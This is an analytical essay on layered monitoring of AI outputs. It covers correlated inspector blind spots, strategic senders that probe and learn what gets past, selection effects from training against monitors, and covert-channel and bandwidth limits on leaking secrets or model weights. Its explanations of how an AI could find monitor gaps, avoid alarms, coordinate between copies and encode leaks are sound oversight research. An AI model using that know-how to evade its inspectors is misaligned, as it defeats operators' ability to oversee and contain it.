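Suppose the operator adds a third inspector, C, to the original pair. If C also misses 10 percent of kinds, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent, whichever kinds C misses. The actual rate depends only on whether C catches kind 10.

| Inspector C | C's own miss rate | Joint miss rate, passive leak | Joint miss rate, strategic sender |
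|---|---|---|---|
| misses only kind 10 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| misses kinds 10 and 20–28 | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| misses kinds 20–29 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| catches only kind 10 | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the inspector with the lowest miss rate in the table does nothing to stop the sender, while adding the one with the highest miss rate stops it completely. In the second row, all three inspectors miss one kind in common. Pairwise tests don't reveal this, because C shares exactly one missed kind with A and exactly one with B, and so appears independent of each.

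Adding an inspector helps against a strategic sender only if it catches something the others all miss, and even that may not be enough. If inspectors A and B both missed five kinds of item and C caught four of them, passive leaks would fall by 80 percent, but a sender who knew the fifth kind would still get through every time. Reducing the number of missed kinds is useful anyway, because the sender may take longer to find one that remains or have less use for it. An operator choosing a third inspector should therefore test candidates on items that got past the first two, since overall accuracy can be misleading.

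### When the set is empty or the content is harmless

If the jointly missed set is empty and the inspectors' verdicts are fixed, the sender gains nothing by choosing what to leak. In the example, an operator can confirm that the set is empty by checking all 100 kinds. For real text, nobody can list all the kinds, and a clean test does not prove that the set is empty. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 takes 4,600 random tests, but if the jointly missed set made up one item in 10,000, that many tests would miss it about 63 percent of the time. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when a model's error rate was below one in 100 million.

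*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) objects that designers can tell users about ordinary errors in advance and reduce them by collecting more data. That is reasonable for passive errors, but a lower error rate only delays a sender who can repeat a success. By Goodfellow's formula, holding the sender to a 5 percent success rate over 10,000 attempts requires an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. If the attempts never end, the error rate has to be zero.

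Goodfellow proposed continually changing the classifier. In his simplest version, it stores every input and never classifies the same one twice, which stops exact repeats. He expected attackers to respond with small variations, and pointed out that someone with a private copy of the classifier could find thousands of different inputs it misclassifies before attacking.

The sender also gains little if the set holds only harmless content. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of malware, which is useful to its author only if it still runs and does what the author wants after being disguised. They add that programmers can alter code in a vast number of ways without breaking it, so this requirement may exclude less than a defender would hope.

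How much a barrier excludes depends on how particular the sender is. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who has to get one particular face past a recognition system with a propagandist who wants to get a faked image past a detector. The propagandist can use any of many damaging images, so one gap in the detector is probably enough. An AI that would settle for any harmful output is like the propagandist, while an AI trying to release one particular secret is like the intruder, unless it can encode the secret in harmless text.

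### When misses are truly random

Multiplying the miss rates also works if misses are random for each item. Suppose each inspector has a 10 percent chance of missing any item, whatever its content, and the two chances are independent. Then θA(x)θB(x) is 0.01 for every x. The maximum equals the average, so a sender has a 1 percent chance of getting an item past both inspectors in a single attempt, no matter what it sends.

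If the operator does not react to blocked items, the sender can still keep trying, with an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 99 percent chance after 459. The randomness must also affect whether an inspector misses an item. Choosing at random which outputs to inspect does not help with kind 10, because both inspectors miss it whenever they look. Inspectors whose verdicts vary between attempts may still miss some items more often than others, and Goodfellow notes that an attacker can track these rates and concentrate on the item missed most often.

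Designers can sometimes supply the randomness themselves. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) analyses a motor and its controller that exchange encrypted messages over three cables. An attacker needs the keys to two cables to forge a majority of the messages. If the attacker can try a fraction τ of all possible keys, the chance of success is τ when the cables share one key, but only about τ²/2 when each has its own randomly chosen key. With separate keys, the designers can keep the attacker's chance of success below one in a million even if the chance of finding any single key is 1.41 in 1,000. Because every key is equally likely, the attacker can choose which cable to attack first but cannot choose a weak key.

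This protection fails if the encryption has a serious flaw that the attacker knows about. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about the internet's 13 root name servers. If each has its own good password, an intruder has to do about 13 times the work, but a back door in software that all of them run would remove almost all of the extra work. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach also recommended randomness. Universal hashing picks the rule for placing entries at random, so an attacker can't work out in advance which entries will collide.

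### When the operator is unsure about the sender

Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that deliberate attacks rule out the use of probabilities. An attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the system's owner does not know what he has discovered or when he will act. In the 100-kinds example, let s be the probability that the sender knows about kind 10 and uses it, and suppose that it otherwise sends kinds at random. For each item,

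P(leak) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.01

If s is 0.01, the result is about 2 percent, twice the figure for a passive leak. If s is 0.1, the result is about 11 percent, nearly all of it from s. Testing the inspectors on random content can't measure s, because it depends on what the sender knows and wants. It may also change quickly, since Littlewood and Strigini expect intruders who discover a hole to exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it.

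## How much must the sender know about the inspectors, and how can it learn?

The strategic sender in the last section knew that both inspectors miss kind 10, so it sent only that kind. A real AI may have only a rough idea of what its inspectors catch, or no idea at first. The operator therefore needs to know how quickly the leak rate rises as the sender learns.

### A little knowledge

In the example of the 100 kinds, suppose the sender recognises kind 10 and uses it for a fraction q of its messages, and picks kinds at random for the rest. Then

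leak rate = q + (1 − q) × 0.01

| q | Leak rate | Leaks per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | about 2% | 20 |
| 5% | about 6% | 60 |
| 20% | about 21% | 208 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

Even when q is 5 percent and the sender is guessing the other 95 percent of the time, the leak rate is six times what the operator measured in tests.

The formula looks like the one at the end of the last section, where s was the probability that the sender knows about kind 10. Setting either q or s to 5 percent gives an average of 60 leaks per 1,000 messages, but the risks differ. If q is 5 percent, there will be about 60 leaks in every 1,000 messages, and the operator will probably notice. If s is 5 percent, there is a 95 percent chance of about 10 leaks per 1,000 messages and a 5 percent chance of 1,000.

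A sender may also know only part of the answer. If it knows the ten kinds that Inspector A misses but nothing about Inspector B, it can pick at random from those ten, and 10 percent of its messages get out. Every fact that halves the list of candidates doubles the leak rate. Such a fact is one bit of information, and seven bits are enough to single out one kind among 100, so the operator's 1 percent depends on keeping about seven bits from the sender.

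### Guessing and learning

A sender that knows nothing about the inspectors can start by probing, which means sending outputs to learn what they block. The table compares two senders. One picks a kind of message at random every time and learns nothing from the result. The other sees whether each message got out, never retries a kind that failed, and keeps using the kind that works.

| Messages sent | At least one leak, guessing | At least one leak, learning | Average leaks, guessing | Average leaks, learning |
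|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 39% | 50% | 0.5 | 12.75 |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 1 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 100% | 10 | 950.5 |

The guesser's chance of at least one leak after n messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The learner finds kind 10 after 50.5 messages on average, because kind 10 is equally likely to come up at any point from the 1st message to the 100th.

Learning mainly helps the sender after the first leak, which comes only slightly sooner than it would by guessing. From then on, everything the learner sends gets out, while the guesser's second leak is as hard to get as its first. The two senders are therefore about equally dangerous if a single leak would be a disaster, as with a usable weapon design, but the learner is far worse if the harm builds up with each leak.

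The learner's chance of success rises in proportion to the number of tries. Gashi and colleagues apply the same rule to an attacker searching for encryption keys and point out that it holds whenever all the candidates are equally likely. They measure security by the attacker's effort, since an attacker has to decide whether a target is worth the trouble. Requiring two keys instead of one helps most against an attacker who would settle for a small chance of success. An attacker who wants a 2 percent chance needs almost ten times the effort, one who wants 20 percent needs a little over three times, and one who wants certainty needs only twice.

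A second key only doubles the attacker's work because he can tell when he has found the first and can then start on the second. If each key has 100 possible values, this takes at most 200 tries. If he learned only whether both keys were right, he might have to try all 10,000 combinations. Operators of AI inspectors similarly choose how much a refusal reveals. A sender learns more from a refusal that names the inspector responsible than from a bare "blocked", but naming the inspector also helps honest users fix their mistakes.

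### When probing carries a risk

So far a failed attempt has cost the sender nothing. Suppose instead that each blocked attempt leads the operator to shut the AI down with probability d, and let p be the chance that any one attempt passes. An attempt can pass (probability p), fail and lead to a shutdown (probability (1 − p)d), or fail without consequences. The last outcome puts the sender back where it was, so only the first two matter:

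P(a message passes before shutdown) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

A high d also hurts an AI that does nothing wrong. The right-hand column shows the chance that an honest AI gets shut down within 1,000 outputs if the inspectors mistakenly block one harmless output in 1,000.

| d | Guessing sender passes before shutdown (p = 0.01) | Honest AI shut down within 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
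| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the operator investigates only one block in a hundred (d = 0.01), a sender that guesses has an even chance. A sender that never retries a failed kind does slightly better, with a 10 percent chance at d = 0.1 and a 63 percent chance at d = 0.01. When p is much smaller than d, the guesser's chance is roughly p/d, so an operator with better inspectors can investigate a smaller share of blocks. If only one message in 10,000 could pass, the guesser's chance at d = 0.01 would be about 1 percent.

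The formula also assumes that the shutdown comes before the next attempt. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Together the two steps could take an hour, long enough for an AI making one attempt per minute to try 60 times. Even blind guessing would then give it a 45 percent chance of a leak, although every blocked attempt eventually leads to a pause. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that OpenAI now recommends alerts that automatically pause the affected run as well as contacting a person, which would remove most of this delay.

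The shutdown also has to last. If the operator keeps restarting the AI unchanged, each restart gives it another first attempt, and 100 restarts bring the chance of a leak back to 63 percent. Running 100 copies that each try once gives the same chance.

### Selection without intent

Training can put an AI's outputs in the gap without the AI wanting to get past its inspectors. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, an automated grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. If the score includes the inspectors' verdicts, training favours whatever the inspectors let through.

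Suppose a model's harmful outputs are initially spread evenly over the 100 kinds. Each round of training halves the frequency of every kind the inspectors catch and doesn't change the frequency of kind 10, which they miss. After ten rounds, the other 99 kinds together are about a tenth as common as kind 10, which now makes up 91 percent of the harmful output. The joint miss rate has therefore risen from 1 percent to 91 percent, although the inspectors haven't changed and the model has no knowledge of them.

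This training has cut total harmful output by 99 percent, but the number of leaks has not changed. A developer who counts the blocked outputs and still assumes that 1 percent of harmful content gets through will underestimate the leaks about a thousandfold.

Leaks become more common if the harmful output also earns a higher score, as can happen in reward hacking, where a model gets its score by unintended means. If kind 10 started as one output in 10,000 and doubled each round, it would make up about 9 percent of all output after ten rounds. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's training guidelines treat avoiding rewards for such behaviour as the first line of defence.

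The guidelines also say that automated graders should not be given a model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors can search it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text may contain things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for keeping out of its final outputs. If graders also penalised suspicious reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks innocent, and the behaviour might stay the same. Withholding the reasoning from graders prevents the monitor's assessment of it from directly shaping the model.

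It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scales then used for frontier models, did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Both findings can be true, because a more capable model may be harder to follow even if its training never rewarded it for hiding anything.

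People can produce the same effect by choosing between finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Tests on the real ranking showed that entering several versions could bring an advantage even when the versions were identical and their scores differed only by luck. A developer who trains ten versions of an AI and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms should also expect some of that good result to be luck, and some of it may come from outputs that the alarms miss.

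### How a fixed test wears out

Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis. A developer normally measures a predictor's accuracy on a holdout set, which is data kept out of training. The measurement is valid because the predictor does not depend on the holdout set. Once the developer changes the predictor in response to the result, the predictor does depend on it, and later measurements on the same holdout set may overstate the predictor's accuracy.

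Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how misleading holdout scores can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated records with 10,000 attributes of random noise and gave each record one of two labels at random, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50 percent. A simulated analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. The analyst kept the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training set and let them vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on both sets.

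The analyst wasn't trying to cheat. Each of the 500 attributes she kept happened to match the holdout labels slightly more often than chance, and together these small coincidences had a large effect. A developer who keeps adjusting an AI until it passes a fixed set of safety tests could make the same mistake.

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how much damage the feedback can do. Suppose a check gives a wrong result with probability β for any choice made without knowledge of the holdout. If k bits are enough to write down all the feedback so far, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and each one leads to a particular next choice. The probability of a wrong result is therefore at most

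2ᵏ × β

Ten bits of feedback can raise a one-in-a-million chance to about one in a thousand, and after twenty bits the bound guarantees nothing.

Feedback that is nearly always the same does less harm, because it allows fewer histories. If at most one of 1,000 yes-or-no answers can be yes, only 1,001 histories are possible, so β can grow about 1,000-fold. If up to two can be yes, β can grow about 500,000-fold. The SparseValidate method therefore stops answering after a set number of yeses.

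The same counting applies to the sender that learns from blocks. After n messages, either its first success came at one of those n messages or it has had none, which makes n + 1 possible histories. The next message can therefore pass with a probability of at most (n + 1) × 0.01, and the learning sender reaches this limit.

Another of their methods, Thresholdout, compares the holdout result with the training result. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it gives the analyst a deliberately imprecise figure, and it stops after too many such cases. When they used this method to repeat the experiment on random noise, the false accuracy disappeared.

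Blurring also has limits. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, states that an ordinary holdout guarantees nothing once the number of adaptively chosen questions reaches the number of records. Better methods can handle roughly the square of the number of records, or on the order of 100 million questions for 10,000 records. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves under a standard assumption that no efficient method can do substantially better.

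These are worst cases, and ordinary machine learning has mostly avoided them. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, and the best models still did well on new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites studies that collected new test sets for three well-known image benchmarks. Scores generally dropped on two of the new sets, but reuse of the old ones explained little or none of the drop. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a learning program's best settings and found no sign of this kind of overfitting in about 60 percent of them.

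The image results are reassuring for cases where developers want their models to work. The easiest way to score well on an image test is usually to get better at recognising images, and that skill carries over to new ones. Training against inspectors may work equally well if the easiest way to pass is to produce harmless outputs. But a strategic sender wants to get harmful content out, so it has to look for the kind of flaw that image researchers had little reason to exploit.

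### Can the operator count on the AI's ignorance?

An AI may start out knowing very little about its inspectors. Beren Millidge (2023) relied on this in a blog post defending the use of many imperfect safety methods at once. He accepted that independence was probably the weakest assumption behind multiplying their failure rates, since a powerful enough AI might break all of them together. He thought this would not happen in practice, because the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced and could not find out without setting off alarms. He also argued that some of the methods would limit the AI's computing power or memory, leaving it less to use against the others. In the calculations above, Millidge expects q to be close to 0 and d close to 1.

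If he is right, 1 percent is a fair estimate for the AI's first attempt, and it won't get many more tries. But an operator would have to show that the AI is ignorant of the inspectors and will stay that way.

It is hard to keep a design secret. Gashi and colleagues ruled out secrecy for their motor controllers because the documentation of the parts was public and an attacker could buy a controller to study. AI companies also publish a good deal about their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises an October 2026 post in which OpenAI described four layers of monitoring, and text like this may enter the training data of later models.

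A sender that knows the general design is still far from knowing about kind 10, but access to the code would bring it closer. In July and August 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for about three weeks, with access to internal code and documentation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. An AI that worked on the same code could find the same flaws.

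To rely on the AI's ignorance, an operator would therefore have to keep the inspectors' code, instructions and test results out of the AI's training data and out of its reach. The operator could then estimate q by asking the AI to get marked test content past the inspectors. A hundred attempts should produce about one leak if q is 0 and about six if q is 5 percent, which is usually enough to tell the two values apart. This works only if the AI tries its best, which it may not do if it recognises the test. OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track how often models recognise tests.

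Even if the AI learns something during a run, it stays in the position of the guesser if it forgets everything between runs, with about 10 leaks per 1,000 messages instead of 950. But a single run can now be long enough for the AI to learn in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

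Memory can also sit outside the model, in files, notes or messages to other agents. If the developer trains the model on records of earlier runs, the training also carries over what the inspectors blocked and what they let through. An operator who relies on the model forgetting earlier runs has to close all of these routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Copies that share their results count as one sender with one memory. They need to share very little, because seven bits are enough to record which of 100 kinds gets through.

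The operator can also keep changing the inspectors, as Goodfellow proposed for classifiers, so that what the sender has learned goes out of date. If the operator replaces them after every m messages, and the gap moves to a new random kind each time, the sender has to start its search again. The average leak rate is then (m + 1)/200 for m up to 100. About half of the messages still leak if the operator replaces the inspectors after every 100 messages, and 5.5 percent leak if it does so after every 10. To stay at 2 percent, it would have to replace them after every three messages. The gap may not move, however, if the operator trains each new filter on much the same data.

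Random checks take fewer resources. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes its first screening for further review. (Frontier training runs and the company's internal coding work skip that screening and go straight to the next layer.) If the further review can detect the content, a sender that keeps using a gap in the first screening will be caught around its twentieth message on average. This limits the number of leaks but doesn't prevent the first few.

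The operator can still hope that an AI will give itself away by probing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some support for this, since a model that can't control what its reasoning reveals may expose a plan before acting on it. The operator can depend on this only if every blocked attempt raises an alarm, somebody or something stops the AI before it can try again, and the AI has no way to learn in private. Gashi and colleagues worried about an attacker who records a few encrypted messages and then spends five or ten years searching for the keys at home, where no alarm will go off. An AI with its own copy of an inspector could likewise probe it without raising an alarm.

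Gaps in the monitoring weaken the argument further. If the operator monitors only a random tenth of the AI's attempts and shuts the AI down whenever a monitored attempt fails, d is 0.1 instead of 1, and the chance of a leak before shutdown rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. If the AI knows which tenth the operator monitors, it can make all its attempts outside that tenth, where d is 0, and keep trying until one gets through.

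## Can a leak be limited by its size when the sender encodes it?

An operator can rarely count on an AI not knowing about its inspectors, so a limit that doesn't depend on what the AI knows would help. Nuclear regulators use a maximum allowable leakage rate, La, to limit how much escapes. The equivalent for an AI would be a limit on the number of bits that leave, regardless of what they mean.

### Becquerels and bits

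The dose from a radioactive leak grows roughly in proportion to the quantity released, so a small leak does little harm.

The harm from leaked information does not grow in proportion to its size. A gigabyte of old weather records may be worthless to a thief, while a 128-bit encryption key, which takes up 16 bytes, may open every file a company owns. The harm also grows unevenly as more of a single key leaks. A thief who knows none of the bits has 2¹²⁸ keys to try, far too many for any computer. Knowing the first 64 bits still leaves 2⁶⁴ keys, or about 18 billion billion, so those bits alone are of little use. Knowing 108 bits leaves about a million keys, which a laptop can try quickly, so the last 20 bits don't have to leak.

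How long a leak must be also depends on what the recipient already knows. If a chemist knows every step of a process except which of 16 catalysts to use, four bits complete the recipe. In the last section, seven bits were enough for one copy of an AI to tell another which of 100 kinds of content gets past the inspectors. A leakage budget in bits is therefore meaningful only for a particular secret and recipient.

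### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The program might do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

Some of the leaks on his list use ordinary storage, such as a file that the owner reads later. Others use channels that serve another purpose, such as the bill that the owner has to receive, where the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson called channels that nobody intended for communication "covert channels". One example is the program's effect on the speed of a shared computer. A trustworthy operating system would have to block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a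 moderately complex system.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would be impractical. Lampson proposed a rule he called masking, under which the customer determines everything that the program puts into a channel. For instance, if the customer can work out the bill from published prices, the program can't choose the amount and so can't encode anything in it. Masking thus removes the choice that makes a sender strategic. Enforcing it on covert channels might require the system to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

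### What noise does to a message

Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits, at which a channel can carry a message reliably under the best possible encoding. The idea comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Millen (1987) connected that theory to covert channels because earlier models showed only whether information could flow, not how fast.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the formula for a channel in which each use is independent of the ones before:

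capacity = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

H(X) is the recipient's uncertainty, in bits, about what the sender will transmit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the recipient has seen what came out. The difference is the information that got through. The maximum covers every way in which the sender could mix its symbols, so capacity already assumes a sender that does its best. A strategic sender can beat an average miss rate, but it can't beat the capacity over a long message, however much it knows. Capacity is therefore a worst-case bound, though only for the channels that the operator has found and described correctly. (Differential privacy also gives a bound of this kind, but on what outputs reveal about any one person's data.)

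Operators can lower the capacity by adding noise. Suppose the channel flips each bit with a probability of 40 percent, so that a single received bit is only slightly better than a coin toss. With f for the probability of a flip,

capacity = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

For f = 0.4 this gives about 0.029 bits per use, so a 128-bit message needs at least about 4,400 uses (128 / 0.029).

| Bits flipped | Capacity (bits per use) | Fewest uses for a 128-bit message |
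|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 128 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 240 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 4,400 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | about 444,000 |
| 50% | 0 | impossible |

Getting close to the minimum requires an elaborate code, but simple repetition also works. If the sender repeats each bit about 350 times and the recipient takes the majority value, the whole message has a 99 percent chance of arriving intact after about 45,000 uses.

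A filter that removes 97 percent of the iodine from leaking air cuts the iodine dose by the same proportion, but noise that removes 97 percent of a channel's capacity only delays the message. The sender takes more than 30 times as long, and the recipient still gets all of it. Lampson pointed out that a program can signal by slowing a computer down, and that with a suitable encoding the data will get through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

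### The thresholds of 1985

The US Department of Defense put numbers on these ideas in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, used to grade computers that handle classified information. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Their section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three threshold rates. The last two columns below show what each rate would allow.

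| Rate of one covert channel | Guidance | Bits per day at this rate | Time to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 bits per second | high, so the system should not contain it | 8.64 million | 1.3 seconds |
| under 1 bit per second | acceptable in most settings | 86,400 | about 2 minutes |
| over 1 bit per 10 seconds | the system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible | 8,640 | about 21 minutes |

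The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally sent it. The threshold of 1 bit per second was a compromise, because slow covert channels were often built deep into a system's design, and closing them would have been expensive or slowed the computer for everyone. Auditing was a way to catch and correct serious leaks without that loss of performance.

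These reasons for the thresholds concern equipment and cost, whereas La is calculated from the harm a leak would do. A channel running just below the auditing threshold could carry 67 keys a day. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, so ten channels at 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, although together they carry 9 bits per second. A limit meant to protect a secret has to cover all the channels together, as La covers all the penetrations in a containment.

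### When the message is short

Moskowitz and Kang objected that capacity is the wrong measure for a short and sensitive message, because it describes what happens in the long run. They imagined a channel without noise in which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, the second 2 ticks, the third 4 and so on. After n bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so

capacity = limit of n / (2ⁿ − 1) as n grows = 0

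Although the channel's capacity is zero, the first four bits arrive without error after 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, a four-bit secret leaks in 15 seconds, 20 bits take about 12 days, and 30 bits take about 34 years, so a 128-bit key is safe. Another of the paper's example channels also has zero capacity, even though it carries 100 bits without error in its first tick and only noise after that.

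They proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. With it, an operator sets limits on a message's length in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. An operator might decide, for example, that no 10-bit message may get out within a week with more than 60 percent fidelity, and can tighten the numbers for more sensitive secrets. This is closer to a dose limit than the 1985 thresholds were, because it is based on the message that would do the harm.

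The operator must still decide which short messages matter under the criterion. Lowering the capacity or meeting the criterion may also slow the system down for honest users. Moskowitz and Kang showed the drawback of adding noise with a database in which any user can veto an update. A user with secrets could signal through its votes, so the system might hide the signal by making every user veto at random. The figures below follow from their formulas for 15 users, with the capacity calculated for this kind of channel.

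| Chance that a user vetoes at random | Average tries to make an honest update | Capacity (bits per try) | Fewest tries to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.33 | about 385 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 0.15 | about 870 |
| 30% | 211 | 0.005 | about 24,800 |

With noise at 30 percent, leaking the key takes 194 times as many tries as without noise and an honest update takes 211 times as many, so the noise hurts honest users at least as much as the leaker.

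The trade-off is sometimes milder. Moskowitz and Kang also designed a "pump", a buffer that passes messages from a less secret part of a system to a more secret one. The pump confirms each message itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the secret side has recently been responding. This gives the secret side much less control over the timing, so it can't easily send back even a small message quickly. They reported no loss of performance when the two sides work at about the same speed. But they believed designers could never completely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems.

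### Keys and model weights

Limits on size work much better for large secrets. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has set, and a thief who has them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 bit per second,

128-bit key: 128 seconds, or about two minutes

1 terabyte of weights: 8 × 10¹² seconds, or about 250,000 years

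The weights are 62.5 billion times as large as the key, so at a wide range of leak speeds, the key gets out almost at once while the weights take too long to be worth stealing.

| Outbound rate | 128-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | about 2 minutes | about 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | about 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits per second | about a ten-thousandth of a second | about 93 days |
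| 1 billion bits per second | about a ten-millionth of a second | about 2.2 hours |

Encoding doesn't help the thief much here. If he accepted less precise weights, for instance with 4 bits per number instead of 16, the theft would take a quarter of the time, but at 1 bit per second that is still more than 60,000 years. Fidelity matters here too, because a developer has to set the limit for the smallest version worth stealing, not for the original file.

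### Limiting the data that leaves

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced "egress bandwidth controls" (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). These limit how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the model weights. If the systems detect unusual traffic that could be a theft, they can block it. Anthropic called the control preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving and why.

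In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the control first among its notable security measures and said it made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic's later 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview repeats that description. Neither report gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

To make stealing two terabytes of weights take at least a year, the company would have to keep total outbound traffic below about 500,000 bits per second. But if the same computers also serve 10,000 customers at once, and each receives 200 characters per second at 8 bits per character, the answers alone amount to 16 million bits per second, enough to carry the weights out in less than 12 days. Customers would notice if raw data replaced all their answers, and data hidden in normal-looking text would travel much more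 slowly. Still, a cap on total traffic can't be lower than the useful traffic, so an operator needs separate and much tighter caps on the routes that don't carry answers.

The developer could also disconnect the machines holding the weights from outside networks, which is called an air gap. Anthropic described its bandwidth limits in 2025 as a step in this direction. In May 2026, it expressed doubt in its public safety roadmap that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The roadmap contains no figures for outbound limits, and the company redacts parts of it to avoid informing attackers.

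Anthropic designed these protections against most non-state attackers. Its February report excludes state programs that target the company specifically, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights. An AI that works inside the company with similar access would resemble such an insider more than an outside thief. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the model sometimes gets relatively sensitive internal access, which raises the risk of exposing data. A rate limit still applies to an insider who can't change it, but it only delays a theft unless somebody notices in time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report, notes that the offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

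The limits do very little to protect small secrets. At 500,000 bits per second, a 3,000-character note on how the company trains its models takes about a twentieth of a second to send. Passwords and working instructions for a weapon are similarly exposed.

### A fixed menu of answers

Small secrets need a much tighter cap, and an operator can get one by letting the AI choose only from a fixed menu. If the menu has k answers, n answers in a row can form kⁿ different sequences. No encoding can distinguish more messages than there are sequences, so the answers carry at most

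log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

or log₂ k bits per answer.

| What the AI may send | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 | 128 |
| one of 16 categories | 4 | 32 |
| one of 1,024 prepared replies | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 characters of free text, from 64 symbols | 6,000 | 1 (in 22 characters) |

The cap holds for a single answer as well as a long series, so it also avoids Moskowitz and Kang's objection to long-run averages. If an operator allows 20 yes-or-no answers, at most 20 bits can leak through them.

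Inspectors reduce this 6,000-bit capacity far less than their block rates suggest. If an inspector blocked 99 percent of all possible 1,000-character texts, the other 1 percent could still carry 6,000 − log₂ 100, or about 5,993 bits. If only one text in a billion passed, about 5,970 bits would remain. Even if an inspector stops nearly all the harmful content in a test, a sender that knows which texts pass may still have almost the full capacity available.

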